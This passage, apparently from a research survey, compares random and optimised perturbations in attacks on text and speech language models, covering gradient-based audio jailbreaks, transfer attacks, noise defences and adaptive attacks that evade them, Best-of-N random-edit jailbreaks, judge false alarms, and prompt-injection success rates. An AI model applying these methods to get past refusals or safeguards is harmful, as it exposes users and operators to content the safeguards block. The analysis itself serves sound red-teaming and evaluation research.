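Optimised tokens did more damage than random ones on all six models, at both edit sizes and by both measures. For GPT-2, random tokens caused 61% of the optimised increase in loss at the smaller size and 65% at the larger one, close to the 66% for the much older LSTM language model in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Measured by output change, random tokens came closer to optimised ones as the edits grew, rising from 75% of the optimised effect to 92% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Once nearly a third of the tokens are wrong, the continuation has little in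 common with the original, whether those tokens were random or optimised.

These shares are far above the 4% to 22% for random typos in Gan and colleagues' test, but the measures and the edits both differ. A token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary almost always turns the sentence into nonsense, whereas a random typo usually leaves the word recognisable. The tester's choice of edit matters more when the permitted edits are milder.

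*PivotAttack* (2026) reports a guided word attack that, with a limit of 100 queries per text, succeeded on 93.5% of one set of texts classified by Qwen2.5 while changing only 1.1% of each text. The attack first looks for the few words that the prediction depends on. Some earlier methods start from random modifications instead, and according to the paper, they often use up their queries before finding a useful direction.

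The direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use models with at most eight billion parameters. Recent studies of larger commercial models have measured the effect of random or ordinary errors. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by several points, even for the largest models it tested. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to minimal thinking, had the largest absolute losses despite its high accuracy on clean questions. The benchmark reports the worst result within each group of changes, so the losses are larger than an average change would cause.

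In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to the wording of prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-nano by 6.87%, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash by 22.30%, and Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, by 35.68%, relative to their accuracy on the original prompts. Larger models seem to handle typos better. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), they kept more of their accuracy as the number of misspelt tokens rose from one to 16, though they still lost some.

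Optimised edits can also work against a commercial model that the search never queried. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) optimised typos and synonyms against a small model trained to judge which of two long answers people would prefer, then gave the altered texts to GPT-4o. Both kinds of edit made GPT-4o a worse judge, typos more than synonyms. The paper did not test random typos on the same texts, so it is unclear how much of the typos' effect came from the optimisation.

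## Speech systems: random noise and optimised noise of similar loudness

Random and optimised noise can be compared fairly only if they are about equally loud. Guo and colleagues did not give the loudness of their random noise, but *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) gives it for both kinds. It tests speech language models, which answer spoken questions in writing. In each model, an audio encoder turns a recording into lists of numbers, and a language model takes those lists as input. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one anyway.

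The seeds were 360 recordings of 15 speakers reading out 180 harmful questions, with each question at two sampling rates. For each model, Peri and colleagues attacked only the recordings that it had handled safely. They counted an attack as successful when another language model, Claude 2.1, judged the new answer both harmful and relevant to the question. Relevance matters because a model that mishears a question can produce alarming text unrelated to it.

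### How the search changes a recording

Projected gradient descent changes a waveform in many small steps. At each step, the program runs the recording through the model and computes a loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to begin a compliant answer. It then computes the gradient for every sample and moves each one by the same small amount α, up or down, in whichever direction should lower the loss:

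*x*(*i* + 1) = Π[*x*(*i*) − α · sign(∇*L*)],

where *x*(*i*) is the recording after *i* steps and ∇*L* is the gradient. The projection, Π, pulls back any sample that has moved further from its original value than a set limit allows. A sample whose gradient keeps the same sign for 20 steps ends up 20α from where it started, while one whose sign alternates hardly moves. Because the program recomputes the gradient after every step, the search can follow a curved path that a single large step would miss.

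Peri and colleagues left out the projection because the successful changes were very quiet without it. They stopped each search at the first success or after 100 steps. The search therefore determined how loud each change was. They reported this loudness as the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the signal-to-noise ratio with the optimised change in place of the noise.

At 60 dB, the change has a thousandth of the speech's amplitude. If the speech averages a tenth of the largest value 16-bit audio can store, a change at 68 dB averages slightly more than the smallest step the format allows.

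The random baseline added white noise to each recording at 60 dB and at a much louder 30 dB. It drew the noise three times at each level and counted as successful if at least one of the three draws succeeded.

### Requests that four models had refused

Two of the models used Flan-T5, a Google language model with three billion parameters, and two used Mistral-7B. One Flan-T5 model skipped an early stage of training on transcription, and one Mistral model had extra safety training on text.

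| Model | Optimised noise (average level) | White noise at 60 dB | White noise at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no transcription training | 93.4% (62 dB) | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 95.2% (64 dB) | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Mistral | 96.6% (68 dB) | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Mistral, extra safety training | 97.0% (68 dB) | 5.0% | 7.3% |

The white noise at 60 dB was slightly louder than the optimised noise and almost always failed. At 30 dB, it had 40 to 80 times the amplitude of the optimised noise but succeeded on at most 7.3% of recordings.

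Raising the white noise by 30 dB changed its success rate by no more than 2.3 percentage points, and lowered it on one model. In the linear classifier, the same increase would raise the failure rate by many orders of magnitude. The few random successes therefore probably came from requests that the model was already close to answering, where almost any change to the recording could change the result. Running the unchanged recordings three more times would show whether some of them succeed without noise.

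The optimiser was allowed more attempts than random noise, but it seldom used them all. On the Mistral model with extra safety training, louder noise succeeded on 7.3% of recordings in three tries. If every recording were equally vulnerable, 20 tries would raise that to 40% and 100 tries to 92%. The true figures would be lower, because recordings surely differ and extra tries would mostly succeed on the same unstable requests again. About 80% of the optimiser's successes on the Mistral models took fewer than 20 steps, which is roughly 78% of recordings for the model with extra safety training. That is nearly twice even the generous 40% estimate for 20 random tries.

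More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Claude's labels scored above 80% on F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases, on 100 hand-labelled answers, so errors were not negligible. The random baseline gives a rough check on false alarms. On the first Flan-T5 model, three tries with quiet noise led to a reported success on 0.3% of recordings, so the judge seems to have wrongly flagged at most about one answer in a thousand. At that rate, false alarms over 100 steps would affect about 10% of recordings, far below 93%. However, answers produced midway through an attack may be harder to judge than plain refusals, so their false-alarm rate could be higher.

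### Perturbations transferred to another model

Attackers without access to a model's parameters can optimise a recording on their own model and play it to the target model. Peri and colleagues tried this on SpeechGPT, a public model that had safely handled 158 of the recordings. Perturbations optimised on the two Flan-T5 models succeeded on 6.3% and 10.4% of them. White noise succeeded on 20.3% at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB.

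The noise figures suggest that SpeechGPT's refusals were so unstable that many changes could break them. This would explain the transfer rate of 10.4% more simply than a weakness shared by the two models. A transfer experiment needs a random control to separate these explanations, because without one the transfer rate would look like evidence of a shared weakness.

But the random noise had three tries and each transferred perturbation had one, so the result doesn't show that optimised noise was worse. If random noise succeeded on the same recordings in every draw, a single draw would succeed about as often as three, on 20% to 22% of recordings. If it never succeeded twice on the same recording, a single draw would succeed on only about 7%. The transferred perturbations may therefore have done about as well as one draw of random noise, or less than half as well.

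Random controls can also show that a transfer is real. Peri and colleagues took perturbations made on the other three in-house models and tried them on the ordinary Mistral model, where they succeeded on 14% to 20% of recordings. White noise succeeded on only about 3%, even with three tries. The models had similar training and data, so transfer was probably easier than it would be between unrelated systems.

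In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) optimised noise to keep a speech language model generating until it reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. This worked on 83% to 87% of recordings across three models. Random noise never worked and barely affected the length of the answers. One model averaged 198 tokens on clean recordings, 206 with random noise and 942 with optimised noise. When optimised noise was transferred between models from different developers, it succeeded 7% to 13% of the time. That is about the same rate as on SpeechGPT, but here the random rate was zero, so the transfer is better evidence of a shared weakness. The paper does not give the loudness of the random noise, so it is unclear whether louder random noise would also have failed.

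Unequal numbers of tries also complicate a test in which Peri and colleagues reused perturbations on different questions for the same model. They tried ten perturbations on each recording and succeeded on 5.1% to 8.2% of recordings, slightly more than white noise did in three tries. On the ordinary Mistral model, the reused perturbations succeeded on 8.2% and the louder noise on 3.4%. If all recordings were equally vulnerable, ten independent draws of that noise would succeed on about 11%, so the extra tries could explain the whole difference. On the first Flan-T5 model, the same calculation gives 2% for noise, compared with 5.1% for the reused perturbations, which suggests that the perturbations kept a little of their effect.

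### Adding random noise to an optimised recording

Random noise rarely causes a jailbreak, but it can often stop an optimised attack from working. Peri and colleagues added white noise at 60 dB to the attacked recordings before passing them to the model, and the success rate fell from 90–94% to 3–8%. (The undefended rates are slightly lower than in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain why.) On the two Mistral models, the remaining success rates of 2.9% and 5.8% were close to the 2.7% and 5.0% seen with white noise alone, so little of the optimiser's effect was left.

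Fewer than one in ten attacks survived the defensive noise, which had only about 1.3 to 2.5 times the amplitude of the adversarial perturbations. Most directions must therefore lead out of the region of inputs on which these models fail, which suggests that the region is narrow. If its boundary were flat and the search stopped just past it, about half of all random shifts would lead further in, and about half of the attacks would survive.

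A harmful answer may depend on several conditions at once, such as the model's choice of each of its first few words. Suppose a recording only just meets four such conditions, and noise independently breaks each with a probability of one half. Then one attack in 16, or about 6%, still works. A search that stops at its first success leaves a recording that only just meets the conditions, and a longer search might find one that meets them by a wider margin.

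Carlini and Wagner had already found, in their attack on DeepSpeech, that random noise too weak to alter the transcript of an ordinary recording could remove their chosen phrases from the transcripts of adversarial ones. They then optimised recordings to withstand noise at −30 dB on their scale, which raised the distortion by about 10 dB, roughly tripling its amplitude. Making recordings survive MP3 compression raised the distortion by about 15 dB.

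An attacker who knows about the defence can adapt to it in speech language models too, but the attack then succeeds less often and needs a louder perturbation. Peri and colleagues tested this on the second Flan-T5 model, with defensive noise at 24 dB. The adapted attack succeeded on 68.2% of recordings, compared with 90.9% when there was no defence. Its average signal-to-perturbation ratio fell from 60 dB to 10 dB, so the perturbation grew about 300-fold, to nearly a third of the speech's amplitude, which a listener would easily hear. The search was still limited to 100 steps, and an attacker who used more might succeed more often. Evading the much quieter defence at 60 dB would probably take a smaller increase, but they did not test that.

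The defence also makes the models less useful. With noise at 60 dB, three of them gave helpful answers to 7 to 9 fewer harmless questions out of 100. Peri and colleagues consider this loss small, whereas *SPIRIT* (2025), which proposes other defences for speech models, treats it as an inevitable drawback. The drop could be partly chance, but all three models got worse.

How well noise works as a defence depends on its loudness relative to the perturbation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, altered recordings so that Seamless, Meta's speech translator, would produce a sentence with a chosen meaning. They succeeded in 52 of 60 cases, and adding noise at 64 dB lowered this only to 45. Their perturbations were plainly audible, with an average score of 1.4 on PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality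 that gives clean recordings about 4.5. The added noise was probably far too quiet to disturb them.

Rounding each sample to 8 bits was much more effective and left only 12 successes. Rounding also adds noise. For speech that averages a tenth of full scale, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 33 dB, which means the noise has about 35 times the amplitude of noise at 64 dB. Resampling the recordings left 21 successes, and MP3 compression left 27.

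None of these treatments restored the correct translation. Liu and colleagues scored how close each output was to the original sentence in meaning, on a scale where their examples of matching sentences scored above 0.5 and unrelated ones below 0.1. The average after treatment never exceeded 0.14, so most of the recordings that stopped producing the chosen sentence must have produced a different wrong one. A tester who counted only the chosen sentences would wrongly conclude that rounding had fixed most of the failures.

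Cheng and colleagues tested noise tolerance more directly. They limited their optimised changes to 0.0001 in any sample, then added random noise whose limit was a multiple of that figure. The attack withstood small amounts of noise, but its success rate declined gradually once the noise was about as large as the optimised change. The decline began at different noise levels in different models because the searches had used different amounts of the permitted range. These results fit both the collapse in *SpeechGuard*, where the noise was at least as loud as the perturbation, and the small effect on Seamless, where the noise was much quieter.

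Playing a perturbation aloud and re-recording it makes it much less robust to further audio processing. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an attack that always succeeded at the original sampling rate. Once an iPhone had recorded the sound, every tested change of sampling rate stopped the attack. A noise-reduction filter also stopped every re-recorded attack, but 70% of attacks that had not been played aloud still worked after filtering. Even so, optimised noise played from a laptop disrupted transcription far more than random background noise did.

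### Making a recogniser produce a chosen sentence

Earlier work on speech recognisers concentrated on attacks that aim for a chosen transcript, for which random noise is an especially weak method. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step in the gradient's direction could make DeepSpeech produce a wrong transcript, but not a chosen one. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, whereas repeated steps found a direction that worked. Each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion. Silence was the easiest target, and they could reach it from any phrase with a distortion below −45 dB.

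Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attacked the same recogniser without its gradients. Their guided random search begins as a genetic algorithm, which uses the recogniser's output scores to rank noisy copies of a recording by the probability of the target phrase. When the transcript is within two edits of the target, the method instead estimates part of the gradient by slightly changing 100 randomly chosen audio samples. A full estimate for a five-second recording would take 80,000 queries per step.

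Taori and colleagues tried 100 recordings, each with a random two-word target. The transcripts matched their targets exactly for 22% of the recordings after 1,000 generations and 35% after 3,000. The final transcripts were on average 2.3 edits away from the target, so many of the failures were near misses. They argue that a near miss can still be useful to an attacker, since people and voice systems tolerate typos.

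Pure random noise would have almost no chance at this task. Taori and colleagues drew their targets from the 1,000 most common English words, which gives 999,000 ordered pairs of different words. Even if noise always turned the recording into one of these pairs, each equally likely, a tester would need 999,000 tries on average to get the chosen one. Real noise would do much worse, because it usually leaves most of the transcript unchanged or garbles it, and neither brings the transcript closer to an unrelated phrase.

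The score helps because it reflects partial progress. A ten-character phrase made of letters and spaces has 27^10, or about 200 trillion, possible forms. Guessing the whole phrase at once could take that many attempts, but being told after each guess which characters were right would reduce the maximum to 27. A recogniser's score is less precise than that feedback, and changing one sound can disturb its neighbours.

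Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, measured how often random noise produces a chosen sentence in a newer system, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. They also tested whether a single perturbation could make many different recordings yield the same phrase, a question Carlini and Wagner had left open. For each of three target phrases, they optimised one perturbation and added it to 1,000 recordings from each of three collections, none of which had been used in the optimisation. The average success rates were 72.8%, 91.5% and 92.6%. Five draws of random noise, each added to all 3,000 recordings, never produced any of the phrases.

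Both kinds of noise had the same maximum amplitude, 0.02, but they could still differ in loudness. The random noise was uniformly distributed between −0.02 and 0.02, so its RMS amplitude was 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115. An optimised perturbation that keeps most samples near the limit could be almost 5 dB louder. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 73%, but it could matter in a closer comparison. The 0% also includes only transcripts that matched the chosen phrases, so random noise may still have changed the transcripts in other ways.

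### When noise really does lower the quality

Random noise can serve as a control for how a perturbation sounds as well as for how it affects the model. Liu and colleagues made white noise with the same energy as each perturbation and asked 20 people to rate both. The listeners generally preferred the optimised perturbations, especially at high strengths. The comparison covered only sound quality, so it does not show how often noise causes a mistranslation.

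It does not isolate the effect of optimisation on sound quality either. Liu and colleagues filtered their perturbations to keep them between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, while white noise covers all frequencies. Testing random noise put through the same filter would have shown how much of the difference came from the filter. The PESQ scores were also less favourable to the optimised recordings than the listeners' judgements were. Recordings with random noise scored higher at the default strength, 1.45 against 1.41, and by a wider margin at the weakest setting, 2.66 against 2.37.

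UTMOS is a neural network that predicts how people would rate the sound quality of a speech recording from 1 to 5. If noise makes a recording sound worse, a lower score is the correct answer. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, therefore searched for changes that would lower the score while keeping the sound good, and compared the predicted scores with ratings from 14 listeners, who heard ten recordings of each kind. The searches altered the waveform, a spectrogram (a map of frequencies over time), or the internal code of EnCodec, a neural audio compressor. The table gives the stronger of the two settings that the listeners heard for each type of search.

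| Recording | Predicted score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Optimised waveform | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Optimised spectrogram | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| Optimised EnCodec code | 1.36 | 3.11 |

With random noise, the UTMOS score and the listeners' rating fell together, and the score was about half a point too high. Optimising the EnCodec code pushed the score 1.75 points below the rating. The listeners rated every optimised version clearly lower than the original. Most of the fall in the score for the altered spectrograms was correct, because those recordings sounded bad, but a tester who looked only at the predicted scores would have counted all of it as a failure of the model.

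The opposite search, for recordings that sound bad but keep a high UTMOS score, was more successful. When Huang and Toda ran it on the waveform, the first step added strong white noise to the speech and the score fell sharply, as it should. Later steps adjusted the noise slightly until the score was high again, although PESQ stayed low. They did not ask the listeners to rate these recordings, because the damage was obvious from PESQ and from their own listening. Their random-noise test alone would have suggested that UTMOS reliably gives noisy speech a low score.

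## Repeated random edits and the refusals of language models

White noise rarely overcame a speech model's refusal in *SpeechGuard*, but Peri and colleagues sampled the noise only three times at each noise level. Two studies from 2024 tested many more attempts, mostly with text. The tester makes random edits to a request that a model should refuse and sends each edited version separately. The model's answers never influence the next edit, so this is random mutation.

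Both studies required only that a person could still understand the request. Most of the edits are much larger than the single swapped letter in the Soweto sentence, and a reader would notice them at once.

### Twenty-five edited versions of each request

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 open models on 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of potentially harmful request. They made 25 edited versions of each request and ran the models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. An unedited request therefore gets the same answer every time, so any gain must come from the edits.

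The study compared two kinds of edit. One inserts a single string of random characters before, after or inside the request. The other replaces, adds or deletes individual characters at scattered positions in the request. The table gives the share of requests that four safety-trained models complied with.

| Model | Unedited | Inserted strings, average | Scattered edits, average | Best single type of edit |
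|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 19.7% | 28.7% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 25.4% | 35.7% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 17.8% | 21.0% | 25.6% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 23.5% | 36.9% | 38.0% |

Across the safety-trained models, the best type of edit raised success by roughly 11 to 21 percentage points. A tester who had to choose one type in advance would usually gain less.

Scattered edits did better than inserted strings on all four models. Vega and colleagues suggest this is because an inserted string leaves most of the original tokens intact, whereas scattered edits break familiar words into unusual tokens. The request keeps its meaning but no longer resembles those in the safety training. Their test of edit size fits this explanation. When they increased the number of changed characters by half and then doubled it, success with scattered edits tended to rise, while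 longer inserted strings made little difference.

Developers trained one version of the Zephyr model to refuse requests followed by gradient-optimised strings. The training also protected the model from random strings that were about as long as those in training or longer, but this protection weakened as the strings got shorter. Image classifiers usually show the opposite pattern, in which training protects against changes up to a certain size but not larger ones. Zephyr also refused harmless questions more often as the random strings after them grew longer, so it may simply have learned to refuse anything followed by a long run of gibberish.

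GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, complied with 34.9% of the unedited requests. This rate was high partly because the collection includes requests for medical and legal advice that a developer may want a model to answer. Deleting characters raised the rate by 9.3 percentage points, and the other types of edit raised it by between 2.7 and 5.3 points.

Vega and colleagues also compared random edits with two more elaborate methods. In PAIR, a second language model reads the answers and rewrites the request to get past the refusal, so the search is targeted. DeepInception wraps the request in a story with randomly drawn details. It uses no feedback, so it is a random method with a more elaborate edit, although researchers often group it with PAIR.

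With about the same number of attempts, PAIR succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests for the four models in the table. The best random edits succeeded on 33% to 56% by the same lenient count, which required only one answer marked as compliant. DeepInception's success rate ranged from 22% on Llama 3.1, where random edits did better, to 95% on Phi 3 Small.

PAIR's lead is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because PAIR often softens a request while rewriting it, and the judge may still count the answer as a success. It did so in one example where the original request was for an insult and PAIR obtained a page of constructive criticism. The random edits didn't change the request's meaning, and they got the model to write the insult.

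### Ten thousand attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) raised the limit to 10,000 attempts per request. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and combined several kinds of random character changes in each attempt. An automated judge checked every answer, and the researchers read all the answers it marked as harmful.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests, or one in 159, when asked once without edits. With random edits, it complied with 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 50% and 89% at the same two limits. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 0% on one unedited attempt and 50% after 10,000 edited ones. A version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful answers, still complied with 52%.

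To test speech models, the researchers had people read the requests aloud, then randomly changed the speed, pitch, volume and background sounds of the recordings. After 7,200 attempts, success rates were 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o's voice service, and 87% on DiVA, an open model. Most of these changes were easy to hear, unlike the optimised noise in *SpeechGuard*.

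Newer models have replaced all of these. Anthropic released its latest, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in November 2026. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current products, but the study's control experiments help explain why repeated random edits work.

### Random answers or random inputs?

Hughes and colleagues normally ran the models at temperature 1, where the same request can get a different answer each time. A model might therefore comply eventually even if the edits had no effect. To check this, the researchers sent each unedited request 500 times and compared the results with those from 500 edited attempts.

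Edited requests succeeded on 24% of the set for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times those for unedited requests, which must have been about 7%, 2.5% and 19%. The 56% and 68% may have been swapped by mistake. As printed, Claude's rate rose by 27 points between attempts 100 and 500 and by 10 over the next 9,500, while GPT-4o's rose by 6 and then 33. Swapping them back gives much more plausible rises of 15 and 22 points for Claude and 18 and 21 for GPT-4o.

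Resending the same words achieved little. If Claude had a 0.6% chance of complying with each request on each attempt, 500 attempts would have succeeded on about 95% of the requests. They succeeded on at most 19%, so Claude must have refused most requests on almost every attempt.

The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, whether the tester resends the original request or draws a new random edit for each attempt. In the first case, *p* is *q*₀, the chance that the model complies with the unedited request. In the second, *p* is *m*, the model's average chance of complying over all the edits the tester might draw. Drawing new edits therefore helps only if *m* is greater than *q*₀.

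Suppose a model complies with a plain request once in 10,000 attempts. It complies 30% of the time with one in 50 edited versions of the request, and never with the rest, so the average *m* is 0.6%. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 5% with the plain request and 95% with the edited versions. A successful version will succeed again 30% of the time when repeated. If every edited version had the same 0.6% chance, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would still be 95%, but a successful version would succeed again only 0.6% of the time. The repeat rate therefore shows whether some edited versions are much more effective than others.

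Hughes and colleagues measured this rate by sending each successful text input another 100 times. At temperature 1, the inputs succeeded again on between 15% of repeats, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 46%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average over six models was 29%. At temperature 0 it was 33%, and most inputs either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. (The caption to these results gives the averages as 32% and 47%, which don't match the individual figures.)

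The researchers interpret the low repeat rates as evidence that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than reliable weaknesses. But Claude's repeat rate of 46% is far above its success rate for a fresh edit, which would be about 0.5% if all requests were equally hard. Some of that difference comes from requests that the model will answer in almost any form, but the rest suggests that some edits work better than others.

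The audio tests separate the two explanations better because they changed the recording and kept the request the same. Successful recordings worked again on about 15% of repeats. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same changes cut the rate to about a tenth of that. Generating the file again changed more than half of its samples slightly. The new file sounded identical, but the rate still fell from 14.6% to 9.7%, so success depended on inaudible details.

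Success also depended on the request. The researchers applied 480 random combinations of audio changes to every request, and no combination worked on more than 4% of the requests for either Gemini model. They then trained statistical models to predict success from the audio settings and an encoding of the original recording. Given one successful attempt and one failure, these models ranked the success higher 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

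Hughes and colleagues found that small adjustments usually made a successful recording less effective, so they suspect that step-by-step optimisation would struggle to beat random attempts. That may be true of searches that adjust speed, pitch and volume, but Peri and colleagues' gradient searches adjusted individual audio samples and succeeded on nearly all recordings.

Running the models at temperature 0 tests the edits without the randomness in the answers. The success rate on text fell only slightly for most models, including a drop of 0.7 points for Claude 3 Opus. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it fell by 27.7 points, more than half of its value, so random answers mattered much more there. The loss was also larger for audio than for text. Resending unedited text at temperature 0 almost never worked, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

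The results in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* are less favourable to edits. Vega and colleagues also sent each unedited request 25 times at temperature 1. This succeeded on 34.0% of requests for Llama 3.1, compared with 25.3% for the best type of edit at the same temperature. On Llama 3, the best edits did slightly better than unedited requests, succeeding on 48.9% compared with 44.9%.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. An unedited request counted as a success if one answer was marked as compliant, but most types of scattered edit needed two such answers, and one type needed three. When one answer was enough for every method, scattered edits beat resending by 14 points on Llama 3 and 25 on Phi 3 Small, but still lost by one point on Llama 3.1. That rule favours the edits, because the judge more often wrongly marked answers to edited requests as compliant.

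The two studies also used different models. Llama 3.1 refused less firmly, so *q*₀ was already high for many requests and edits could not raise it as much. Hughes and colleagues made more extensive edits.

In tests by Vega and colleagues, a higher temperature reduced the advantage of edited requests over unedited ones, mainly because unedited requests succeeded more often. With deleted characters, the success rate on Llama 3 rose from 40.0% at temperature 0 to 48.9% at temperature 1, and on Llama 3.1 it hardly changed. These figures don't support their conclusion that random sampling usually makes answers safer and that services may increase the risk by letting users set the temperature to 0.

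### Why random attempts do better against refusals

Hughes and colleagues reached success rates of 78% and 89% by making far more attempts than were made in the experiments where random changes almost never worked. The chance of success per attempt was low in both cases. If all requests were equally hard, reaching 41% in 100 attempts would require a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt. White noise succeeded in about 0.9% of attempts on one of Peri and colleagues' models. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but random edits to text were evidently not far more effective per attempt than noise.

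They could do so because each attempt was cheap. A run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and needed no access to the model's parameters or output probabilities. Determining whether a targeted search would have achieved more for the same money would require comparing the methods with equal amounts of computation.

More attempts help because refusal is probabilistic. A classifier gives the same label every time it receives the same text, but a chatbot at temperature 1 samples its answer one token at a time, so a request that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 may still succeed on the next try. Edits also change the probability of refusal, so a tester who keeps generating new versions is bound to find some that the chatbot is less likely to refuse.

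The definition of success is also broad. Any answer that gives relevant help counts, even if it is incomplete, and the number of such answers is enormous. By contrast, Ziv and colleagues' random noise never produced a chosen sentence, because only one transcript counted.

Requests still differ greatly in difficulty. If every request had the same 0.5% chance of success per attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have complied with 93% of requests after 500 attempts, yet it still refused 22% after 10,000. The number of attempts needed for a single request often varied by several orders of magnitude between models. The ranking of requests by difficulty was more stable, with rank correlations between models typically 0.6 to 0.8. Because difficulty varies so widely between requests, the success rate climbs slowly, along a curve regular enough for testers to extrapolate.

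### Judges' mistakes over many attempts

Vega and colleagues had people check 1,220 sets of 25 answers to measure how often repeated attempts produce false alarms. When a set contained no successes, the judge wrongly reported a success 2.4% of the time for unedited requests and 16% to 20% of the time for the three kinds of scattered edit.

If the judge's mistakes on 2.4% of answers had been independent, about 46% of the sets would have contained a false alarm. The measured rate was lower, so the mistakes tended to repeat. It is still high enough to distort a comparison between edited and unedited requests, because a request gets 25 different answers when edited and only one when left unedited at temperature 0.

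For scattered edits, they counted a set of 25 answers as a success only if the judge marked at least two or three as compliant. This reduced false alarms to between 5% and 11%, while the judge missed 8% to 10% of the sets that did contain a compliant answer. Requiring more than one marked answer also lowered the best gain on Phi 3 Small from 39.1 points to 21.3. The same rule would not work for 10,000 attempts, because a real success may occur only once.

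Hughes and colleagues instead checked the judge's results by hand. They first excluded answers that were very short or merely repeated the request, since these had often caused the judge to make mistakes, and then read every remaining answer marked as harmful. Their rates are therefore less likely to include the kind of false positives that *A Coin Flip for Safety* found in automated scoring of the same method.

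Having a person check the answers after the search can instead make the success rate too low. The search stops at the first answer the judge marks as a success. If the person later rejects that answer, the request counts as a failure, although attempt 3,000 or 8,000 might have succeeded. The researchers think this explains why the rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at high numbers of attempts. Continuing the search after each rejected answer would remove the problem.

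*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used a panel of judges and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five models from different developers rated the answer as harmful. For PAIR attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the successes reported during the search passed this test. The share was 54.4% for tree search, a related method that develops several rewritten requests at once and drops the weakest. PAIR could send far more prompts per request, so accumulated false alarms may explain part of the difference.

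The panel probably missed some real successes. Four of the judges rated between 58% and 67% of the disputed answers as harmful, while the fifth rated only 20% as harmful. An answer needed four votes to count as a success, so whenever the fifth judge voted no, all the others had to agree.

### Measurements on models from 2026

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Two of the attack methods used no feedback from the target model. One applied six fixed transformations to the text of each request, and the other had a language model reword the request once to make it more persuasive. Another method, tree search, used the target's answers to guide further rewriting.

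| Method | Feedback | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row has a different denominator from the others because it counts each transformed prompt separately, while a whole tree search counts as one attempt however many prompts it sends. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the set, and the 17 against Fable 5 came from at most 17 requests, or 0.2%. Tree search's success rate on Opus 4.8 was still at least eight times as high, although it also sent more prompts.

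Feedback mattered much less on Fable 5.1, where a single rewording succeeded almost as often as tree search. The kind of edit can therefore matter as much as whether a search guides it. The comparison between models is less controlled, because Franco used a newer language model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. The fixed transformations were also not random, and six tries per request cannot show what thousands of random edits would achieve.

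Anthropic has published success rates for prompt injection at different numbers of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The agent should ignore these instructions, which is different from refusing a user's request, but in both cases the question is whether repeated attempts eventually succeed. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's safety tests.

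When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached 79%. The slower rise means that some attacks or tasks were much harder than others, as with the harmful requests.

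Later models have improved on this kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, calls it the company's most robust model as of September 2026 on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But when it worked as an agent without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

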